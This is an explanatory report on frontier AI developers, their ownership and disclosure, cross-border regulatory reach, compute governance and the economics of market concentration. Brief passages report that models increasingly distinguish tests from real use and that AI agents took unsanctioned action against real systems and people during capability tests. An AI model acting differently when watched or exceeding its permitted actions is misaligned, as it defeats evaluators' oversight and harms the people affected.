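# Who develops frontier AI, and how far national regulators can reach them

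## What frontier AI is and what regulating it involves

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence that exists at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The term is relative, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier when another developer releases a better one.

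Few organisations can train such a model, and most of those that do are in the United States or China, but people use the models nearly everywhere. A government worried about what these models do, or about the power of the companies behind them, will often find that the company is abroad, the computers are in a third country and only the users are within its borders.

### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It feeds the network a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, until the network has learned the patterns in the data. The result is a large file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model to answer requests, a process called inference.

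Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Several laws set thresholds based on it.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives in full on its page *General-purpose AI models*, requires a model to show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other products. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission gives large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, as the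 typical example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models are a subset of this class. A general-purpose model can still be far less capable than the best models.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself, rather than building products on another organisation's models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) puts a version of this definition into law. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (roughly the same thing as a GPAI model) using more than 10^26 operations. The EU's closest term, "provider", is broader, because *Article 3* of the EU AI Act also covers a body that commissions a model from others and puts it on the market. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release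 their own general-purpose models, but fall below California's threshold on the outside estimates that Schwab and colleagues use. The number of frontier developers therefore depends partly on the definition used.

### From chip design to user

Economists call the early steps of a supply chain upstream and the steps nearer the final user downstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the AI supply chain back to electricity and refined minerals such as gallium. For a regulator interested in models, the first step that matters is usually designing the specialised chips.

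A chip design is information, and a government is unlikely to be able to watch engineers work on it. But it can tell the designer what a chip must or must not do and which foreign customers may buy it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) collect proposals of this sort, including physical limits on how chips can be networked together and hardware that would let an authority enforce rules remotely. They note that some ideas for governing computing power are being piloted, while others still need fundamental research.

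Chip factories are easier to watch. An advanced plant is hard to hide, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from a single company, as Akimitsu notes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways governments could use control over chip production to halt AI activities they consider dangerous, chiefly by keeping certain actors from getting the hardware. They could look out for new plants and withhold equipment or silicon wafers. They could also send inspectors to check that a plant makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips. In the extreme case, they could shut a plant down and let others confirm the closure by satellite. No agreement to do this exists, but current export controls on chips work at the same point in the supply chain.

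The chips then go into data centres. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them working as one cluster, with a large power supply, which is why Sastry and colleagues think computing power is the input a government can control most easily. An official can find a big cluster, measure its capacity and deny someone access to it. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because they are files that can be copied for almost nothing. Some developers own their data centres and others rent from a cloud company, which the regulator can also question. The regulator could require the cloud company to report very large training jobs, or order it to cut off a customer. These powers would let the state see into private computing. Sastry and colleagues count threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the centralisation of power among the risks, and would leave small-scale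 computing alone.

Training starts with collecting and cleaning data, which raises copyright and privacy questions. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns broad patterns from that data. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. A regulator in the developer's own country could require notice of a large training run or forbid one. A foreign regulator can see little more than a building that uses a lot of power.

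The size of a training run is also a weaker guide to a model's capability than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer at inference. They also describe distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it requires a stronger model to already exist, but it lets other developers catch up cheaply, even when the teacher's weights are secret.

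Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A regulator could ask for the results, run its own tests or make release depend on them. But Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models in the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped have the power to act on their findings.

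Testing itself can also cause harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with software tools and little supervision) that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. A regulator whose powers begin at release would be too late to prevent cases like these.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on machines it controls and offer access through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection through which other software sends requests. The developer can then refuse a request, block a user or switch the model off, and a government with power over the developer can order it to do so. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, alter it, remove its safeguards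 and run it without monitoring. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall such a model. An order to the developer may end further downloads from that source, but it does not affect existing copies.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Developers use some models only inside the company, and outsiders know least about those.

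Products and users come last. A developer or another firm combines the model with other software to make something people can use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product built around several models. Most national regulators already have powers here, since the banks, hospitals and shops that use AI operate in their countries. Schwab and colleagues found that duties mostly fall on such firms, online platforms and purchasers. South Korea has placed some binding obligations on model providers, but no jurisdiction in the study outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

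A bank can choose how it uses a model but can do little to change the model's capabilities, because the developer settled those in training. The bank may also know little about the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for a firm's limited view of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. The steps in the chain where a single order could change a model for users everywhere take place in a few countries. Models are used in every country, but only after the developer has made the most important decisions about them.

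### Two kinds of regulator

A competition authority looks at market power. It asks whether a firm can raise prices, shut out rivals or tie one product to another, and it works through merger reviews, investigations and orders to change conduct. An AI or product-safety regulator looks at harm, and its tools are testing duties, incident reports, bans and recalls. Either problem can easily occur without the other, since a monopolist might sell a very safe model and firms in fierce competition might sell dangerous ones.

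If a cloud company invests in a developer and also supplies it with computing power, the competition authority wants to know whether other developers can still get computing power on fair terms, while the safety regulator wants to know who tested the model and who can switch it off.

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* says the central issue for competition is whether these markets stay contestable, meaning that the threat of new entrants keeps the leading firms in check, however few they are. The OECD sees real rivalry among developers so far, with falling prices and frequent changes of leader, but more serious structural risks in chips and cloud services. It leaves open whether concentration in those two markets harms competition, since that depends on how the firms behave.

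Safety and competition goals can also conflict. A competition authority sees a problem when a few firms control the chip supply. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, calls the same concentration "a governance asset" that states should preserve, because new chips then come from a few known sources and inspectors would have fewer plants to watch. I think these views differ in their aims but are consistent on the facts. A narrow supply chain makes supervision easier, and it also gives the few suppliers, and the governments with authority over them, power over everyone who depends on the chips.

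Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they lie abroad or in state hands, and that governments fight over them with export controls and industrial policy instead. "Cannot" seems a little strong, since competition authorities do review mergers between foreign companies that sell into their markets. But they can hardly break up a foreign monopolist whose own government wants to keep it whole, and safety regulators face much the same difficulty.

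### Making a rule and making it stick

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to prescribe, which is its authority to make rules that cover someone, from its power to enforce, which is its legal and practical ability to make that person obey. Suppose a country requires a safety label on every toy sold there, and a mail-order shop abroad sends unlabelled toys to customers in the country. The state's power to prescribe lets parliament write the law to cover these sales and lets the regulator fine the shop. But the shop has no office, warehouse or bank account in the country, and it ignores the fine. The regulator cannot send bailiffs across the border to enforce it, and a court in the shop's own country may well refuse to collect another state's fine, so the fine goes unpaid even though it is valid.

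Customs officers can still stop the parcels, and the state can tell local payment companies to refuse the shop's business. If the shop earns half its income in the country, it will probably pay up to keep selling there. All of this depends on the shop needing something within the country's reach.

A frontier developer with offices and many paying customers in a country has a reason to comply with that country's regulator, because it wants to keep doing business there. A developer that has published its model's weights and has never charged anyone in the country has much less to lose by ignoring the regulator, and people there already have copies of the weights.

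Schwab and colleagues write that states without a frontier developer must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax". They present the sceptical view of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks such states should focus on how people deploy AI. He points to repeated delays in carrying out the EU's AI Act and to the political fragility of enforcement against frontier developers. The opposing argument is that these states matter to developers as markets, and that rules on deployment arrive after training has fixed what a model can do. Much of this dispute is about enforcement, since hardly anyone doubts that a parliament can write the rules.

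### Two questions, and a claim to test

This report covers who develops frontier AI, how that has changed, and what it means for a government that wants to regulate the developers. The options for regulation depend heavily on who the developers are. A regulator can keep up with two developers more easily than with twenty, and a start-up that rents its computers has a weak point that a company with its own data centres lacks.

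The overwhelming majority of leading AI models come from the United States and China, although chips, data centres, users and copies of published models are spread over many countries. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, a measure that includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones. The specialised newcomers in that group also come from the United States and China. It is much less clear whether the spread of everything else gives other governments any real power over the developers, and the answer may differ between a country with chip plants and one with only customers.

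## The kinds of organisation that develop frontier models

What a government can demand of a developer depends partly on the kind of organisation it is. News reports often sort developers into start-ups, established firms and research labs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has some features of all three but doesn't fit any of them well. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. It still raises money from private investors, as start-ups do, and in late 2026 it was asking them to value it at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). DeepSeek in China is also hard to classify. It was founded only in 2023, but it grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which financed it in place of the usual venture capital. It publishes papers and model weights, as a research lab would, and also sells access to its models.

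The three labels mix up age, size and purpose, and a regulator cannot tell from any of these who can give the organisation orders. It is more useful to group developers by who controls them, who funds them and what they must publish by law. On that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic are in one group, as companies that started out independent and grew very large. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance develop models inside big technology firms, while xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Younger specialists, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, form another group, and universities, non-profit institutes and state-backed labs make up the rest.

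### Who releases notable models

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, which its staff select by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, uses this database and cautions that it is not a census. The chapter reports 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together five, and universities alone one. The other two fall outside these categories.

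| Organisation | Notable models in 2025 | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | Company under a non-profit foundation |
| Google | 12 | Technology firm |
| Alibaba | 11 | Technology firm |
| Anthropic | 7 | Public benefit corporation |
| xAI | 5 | Part of SpaceX since 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | Younger specialist |
| LG AI Research | 4 | Division of an electronics group |
| Tsinghua University | 4 | University |
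| ByteDance, Meta | 3 each | Technology firms |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | 3 each | Younger specialists |
| University of Illinois | 3 | University |
| MiniMax | 2 | Younger specialist |
| Nvidia | 2 | Chip company |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | 1 | Non-profit institute |

Tsinghua has four models, although the total for all universities is one. This is probably because the count by organisation lists a joint model under every institution involved, and Tsinghua made most of its four with companies.

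These figures come from the PDF of the chapter, which uses a snapshot of the database from 12 February 2026. Epoch keeps adding models, including old ones. By November 2026, the web version of the chapter from Stanford HAI showed 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, compared with 50 and 30 in the PDF, so the counts for individual organisations have probably risen too. The count of academic models may rise more than most through late additions, because citations take time to build up.

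A notable model is also not necessarily a frontier model. LG AI Research has as many models in the table as DeepSeek, but the count doesn't measure quality, and a developer that releases many versions of its model may score higher than one that releases a single excellent model. The sector totals are more reliable, because no plausible revision would close a gap of 87 to one.

### From universities to companies

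Until about 2014, universities released most of the notable models. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two video-game graphics cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that beat its rivals by a wide margin. Google bought the three researchers' small company in 2013 and DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. In 2017, a team of mostly Google employees published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

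By then the best results took more chips than a university could usually pay for. As a non-profit, OpenAI ran into the same problem. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the non-profit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed to scale up research and deployment. Sutskever went where the funding was, moving from Toronto to Google, then co-founding OpenAI and, in 2024, a start-up of his own.

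Between 2014 and 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua each produced 26 notable models, the most of any university, and Carnegie Mellon produced 25, while Google produced 191. OpenAI produced 19 in 2025 alone.

The move from universities to companies also reduced what outsiders can find out. Academic researchers normally publish their methods because their careers depend on it. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Regulators can no longer rely on published papers for this information, so they have to ask the companies and need the legal power to compel an answer.

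### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took its present form on 28 October 2025, when the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public benefit as well as returns for shareholders. At the time, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. Microsoft (2025) put its own stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Later funding rounds will have changed both percentages, but the Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake because it has the right to appoint the company's directors.

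The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its main offices, took part in the 18 months of negotiation that led to this arrangement. They had a say because American states supervise the assets of charities. Neither office is an AI regulator, and neither would have had this influence if OpenAI had been founded as an ordinary company.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in the autumn of 2026 that the company would be ready for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* names the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among those then discussing a new funding round. By 1 December, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the round from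 $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Until it files for a listing, OpenAI has no general duty to publish audited accounts. The Foundation, as a charity, must file a public tax return each year, but the return does not cover the company's finances.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff and is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The IPO raised $81.3 billion and was the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it lists, describes five classes of share.

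| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
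| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Most of the ownership of Anthropic therefore carries little control. Citing the final prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon has 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N. The trust has no economic stake, and its trustees are meant to be financially disinterested, yet it chooses four of the seven directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to work through the directors it appoints.

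The board's independence under this arrangement is open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could resist the founders only with enough employees on its side. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board has a separate safety and risk committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace the whole board.

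The listing has required Anthropic to disclose a good deal about itself. IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that the filing gave investors their first detailed view of the company's audited finances, including an equipment lease that costs about $125.2 billion over five years. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, notes that Anthropic also warns in the filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. However, Anthropic doesn't have to name everyone who owns it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus leaves out most investors with less than 5%. One of these is reportedly GIC, a Singapore government fund that has invested more than $4.5 billion. A regulator worried about foreign state ownership would need other sources for a full list of investors.

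### Divisions of technology firms

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google's own AI lab. Meta develops its models in-house, as do the Chinese firms Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. Revenue from advertising, online shopping and cloud services pays for the work, so these divisions need to persuade their own top management, rather than outside investors, that a training run is worthwhile.

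AI labs inside large technology companies usually have no separate board with a public mission. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. The parent company controls the lab, and often very few people control the parent company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, and Alphabet's two founders hold a majority there. Anthropic's founders took some of their share structure from Zuckerberg's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

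Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are listed companies and publish detailed accounts, but only for the group as a whole. Outsiders can see what Alphabet spends on data centres, but not what it cost to train a particular Gemini model. ByteDance is private and publishes much less. A stock-market listing does not guarantee technical disclosure, however. Google has been a public company since 2004 and is still one of the three developers that Stanford HAI names for withholding parameter counts and training details. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which may or may not include the results of a test for dangerous abilities.

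### xAI within SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023 and merged it with his social network X two years later. SpaceX, which he also controls, took over the combined company in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI now shares a listed parent with a rocket business, the Starlink satellite internet service and a social network.

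SpaceX's accounts have the same limits as Google's, because investors buy shares in the AI and rocket businesses together. Its relationship with governments is less usual. The United States relies on SpaceX to launch military satellites and astronauts, so an American official who wants to be strict with xAI must consider that the government would struggle to replace SpaceX as a supplier. Foreign governments could put pressure on the company by withholding the permission Starlink needs to sell internet access in their countries.

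### The younger specialists

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that do little except develop and sell AI models. All four released notable models in 2025. Moonshot has raised venture capital from investors including Alibaba. Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now have to publish audited accounts, whereas DeepSeek, as a private company, does not.

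DeepSeek has published its weights and unusually detailed papers on how it trained its models. Anthropic's prospectus contains a great deal of financial information but almost no technical information of this kind. A regulator who needs both will rarely find them in the same developer.

Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was founded in Paris in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, has been its largest shareholder since 2025. Mistral isn't among the twenty organisations in the AI Index chart for 2025. The lowest-ranked of those have one model each, so Mistral can have had at most one. It is also below California's compute threshold, so although it develops general-purpose models, it is hard to call it a frontier developer.

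Some American start-ups have well-known researchers and billions of dollars but have released little. Two examples are Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in 2025. Neither had released a frontier model by the end of that year, and neither is on the chart. A law that applies only once a model is on the market would not cover such a company until it released one, which could take years. California's SB 53 could apply earlier, once the company starts a large enough training run.

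### Universities, institutes and state-backed labs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle non-profit founded in 2014 by Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder. It releases its training data and code along with its models' weights, which hardly any other developers do. In 2025 developers made the training code open source for only four of the 95 notable models. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful data selection. But Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, and comparable results on selected tests don't put Ai2 at the frontier. As charities, Ai2 and the OpenAI Foundation must publish yearly tax returns.

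Tsinghua now contributes to frontier development largely through companies, either as a research partner or, in the case of Z.ai, as the place where the company began. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models and has published weights since 2023. The institute isn't among the twenty organisations on the 2025 chart either. The government that funds a state lab mostly decides what the lab discloses.

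Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI through its fund MGX. Buying shares lets a state hold an interest in frontier AI without training models itself. A minority stake is unlikely to give Abu Dhabi much say over OpenAI's models, especially since the company's directors answer to a foundation.

### What the type of organisation means for a regulator

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Regulators, foreign ministries and users who suffer harm cannot sue on that ground. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law requires it to send the report only to shareholders.

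The legal form mostly protects directors who choose caution. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if that reduces near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. If a regulator asked for an expensive delay, the legal form would let Anthropic's directors agree with less fear of a lawsuit than directors of an ordinary company, but it wouldn't require them to.

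A stock-market listing helps even governments that have no power over the developer. An official in Nairobi can read Anthropic's filings for free and see which companies it depends on for computing. Anthropic risks penalties from the American securities regulator if it misleads investors, so the filings are probably more reliable than its blog posts. For OpenAI, the same official has to rely on press reports and whatever the company chooses to disclose.

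A developer's parent group matters mainly because of what it owns abroad. Google has offices and advertising customers in most large economies, so a regulator there can often deal with a local subsidiary. In 2024 a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's bank accounts in the country to secure payment of fines against X, even though SpaceX and X were then separate companies under Musk's control. Now that xAI, X and Starlink belong to one group, a court would find that step easier to justify. A large group can also pay a fine that would deter a start-up, and it can afford years of appeals. DeepSeek's main backer is a hedge fund that invests in China, so a foreign court would probably find very few assets to freeze.

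## What it costs to become a frontier developer

xAI and DeepSeek both date from 2023, and within two years each had a model close to the best in the world, so newcomers can get in. Universities have mostly dropped out, however, because a developer must spend heavily before it has anything to sell.

A newcomer also has to consider how much it could get back if it failed. Economists call a cost sunk when the firm cannot recover it. A taxi driver who quits can sell the car but can't recover the months spent learning the streets. Sunk costs tend to protect established firms, which have already paid them and can survive a price war by charging just enough to cover their running costs. A newcomer that expects a price war may therefore stay out.

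### What developers pay for before the first sale

Computing is usually the largest cost. Epoch AI estimated that hardware makes up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. A developer that buys chips can recover part of the price by reselling them or renting them out. The chip time used in a training run can't be recovered, whether the developer owns the chips or rents them.

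The final training run is a small part of the computing bill. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that a published "training cost" could be as little as a tenth of what a developer spends on computing to produce its models.

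Money spent on salaries can't be recovered either. Newcomers pay more for staff than the leaders do, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), because good researchers want to work at companies that already have chips and other good researchers. A new company therefore often has to hire people away from the leaders at a premium. The supply of such people grows slowly because the skills take years to learn. In 2022, 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from 21% in 2004, which leaves fewer people to teach at universities.

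The case for data as a barrier is weaker. Early developers collected text from the web when few sites objected. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites later blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, and they note that Google, Meta and xAI can train on material from their own platforms. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), however, argues that competition authorities' fears about control over data are unjustified and overstated. The strongest evidence for that view is a change in how developers train models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that progress now depends heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in a virtual environment that checks its answers. A developer with few users can build such environments, but it has to pay engineers to do so, so part of the spending on data has only moved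 to engineering.

Capital lets a developer pay for all of this while it waits for revenue. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, and revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Investors had to cover the gap, whereas Google could have covered a gap that size from its advertising business.

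Distribution, the means of reaching customers, is the one input a developer can mostly pay for after the model exists. Google and Microsoft already had office software to put their models in, and xAI had a social network. A start-up has to win users one by one, and many people stay with the first chatbot they tried. It can't recover the money it spends on advertising, just as it can't recover the cost of training.

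### Average cost and the advantage of size

Developers sell a model's output in tokens, which are short pieces of text about the length of a syllable or a word. Suppose a developer spends F dollars on training, sells Q million tokens over the model's life and pays c dollars to produce each million. Its average cost per million tokens is then

F/Q + c

Suppose a developer spends $500 million to train a model and $1 to produce each million tokens, figures chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. If it sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $5 to the cost of every million, and the average is $6. If it sells 1,000 trillion, training adds only 50 cents, and the average falls to $1.50.

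| Fixed cost (F) | Tokens sold | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 100 trillion | $6.00 |
| $500 million | 1,000 trillion | $1.50 |
| $50 million | 100 trillion | $1.50 |
| $5 billion | 1,000 trillion | $6.00 |

A newcomer with the same training bill as the leader and a tenth of its sales would lose money at any price below $6, while the leader would profit at $2. To match the leader's average cost, the newcomer would have to spend only a tenth as much on training. In the last row, F includes all the research computing in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Even a developer selling 1,000 trillion tokens would then have to charge more than $6 to break even.

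Many developers have too little sales volume to spread their training costs over. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This gives the Chinese firms more reason to keep training costs down.

Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost structure of frontier AI favours concentration. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and running it costs little per request. This creates economies of scale, because each extra sale lowers the average cost. There are also economies of scope, because one pre-trained model can edit text, check code and plan holidays. A firm that only wanted to sell a code checker would still need to pay for most of the same pre-training or build on someone else's model.

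The same formula gives a rough limit on the number of developers a market can support. At a price of p dollars, each million tokens contributes p − c towards training, so total sales of Q million tokens can pay for (p − c)Q/F training bills. At a price of $2, total sales of 1,000 trillion tokens contribute $1 billion, enough for two developers that spend $500 million each. If F triples while sales only double, the market can pay for only one. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards monopoly, but say it is unclear whether the investment a developer needs or the profits it can expect will grow faster.

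Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. In their later paper, Vipra and Korinek call the competition fierce and treat monopoly as a risk for the future. They take xAI's rise as proof that the market is contestable for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few can afford to.

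### The natural-monopoly argument

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Railways and electricity grids are the usual examples, since a second set of tracks between the same towns would mostly be a waste. Governments have often let such a firm keep its monopoly but regulated its prices and service.

*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) argues that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies. This is most likely, it argues, where development and computing costs are especially high and network effects are strong, meaning that a product improves as more people use it. Training is expensive but each answer is cheap to produce, so the average cost of an answer should fall as the number of users grows. Users also supply data that improve the system, which attracts more users. Narechania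 and Ganesh Sitaraman extended the argument to other parts of the AI supply chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

In the simple cost model, one developer serving everyone spends F + cQ. Two developers that split the customers spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train its own model. The second developer always adds F, so the industry passes the test for natural monopoly even if F is tiny. But the duplication matters less as sales grow. With the illustrative numbers and sales of 1,000 trillion tokens, a second developer raises the industry's total cost by a third, from $1.5 billion to $2 billion. With sales ten times higher, it raises the total by less than 5%, from $10.5 billion to $11 billion.

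Goldstein and Salib make much the same point in their reply to Narechania, arguing that the fixed cost has to be compared with the size of the market. If a training run costs around $1 billion and running the model costs about $5 billion, revenue of more than $10 billion leaves plenty of room for rivals. They also note that a firm loses its cost advantage once it reaches full capacity, which limits developers that cannot get enough chips. They expect network effects from user data to matter much less now that reinforcement learning drives progress.

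Their calculation seems too generous, because the $1 billion covers only a training run. If the fixed cost were the $5 billion that OpenAI probably spent on research computing in 2024, most of the margin would disappear even before salaries. Narechania conceded in 2022 that the fixed costs of software were small compared with those of a power plant and a grid, but that is hard to apply to a company with costs as high as Anthropic's.

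More recent figures support Goldstein and Salib's conclusion better than their own do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times what it was a year earlier. Its spending on computing and infrastructure, which covers both training and serving customers, rose less than fourfold to $8.95 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year but had its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. If revenue keeps growing faster than costs, the market can support several developers, although each will have to be very large.

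### Why followers pay less

A frontier model has a short commercial life. The OECD finds that models offering the best performance for their price keep that position for only a few months, and that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A developer with the best model this year must pay for another to stay ahead next year, so its past spending gives it limited protection.

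The newcomer's model becomes obsolete just as fast as the leader's. In the formula, Q counts only the tokens a developer sells before customers switch to a better model, so a shorter life raises every developer's average cost. Rapid obsolescence makes it easier to overtake the leader, but harder for any developer, including the new leader, to recover what it spent.

Followers have an advantage in computing costs. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that better techniques halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $63 million two years later. Goldstein and Salib observe that the railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends much less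 on computing than the leader ends up only a little behind.

Followers can also copy the leading developers. Researchers at the frontier spend most of their computing budget finding out what works, and a rival that learns the answer can skip the failed experiments. If a model's weights are published, a rival can adapt the finished model, although it then relies on somebody else to keep publishing. Leading developers have responded by keeping more of their work secret. Korinek and Vipra write that most of them shared their findings on model design quite freely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A rival can still train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, even if the stronger model's developer publishes nothing.

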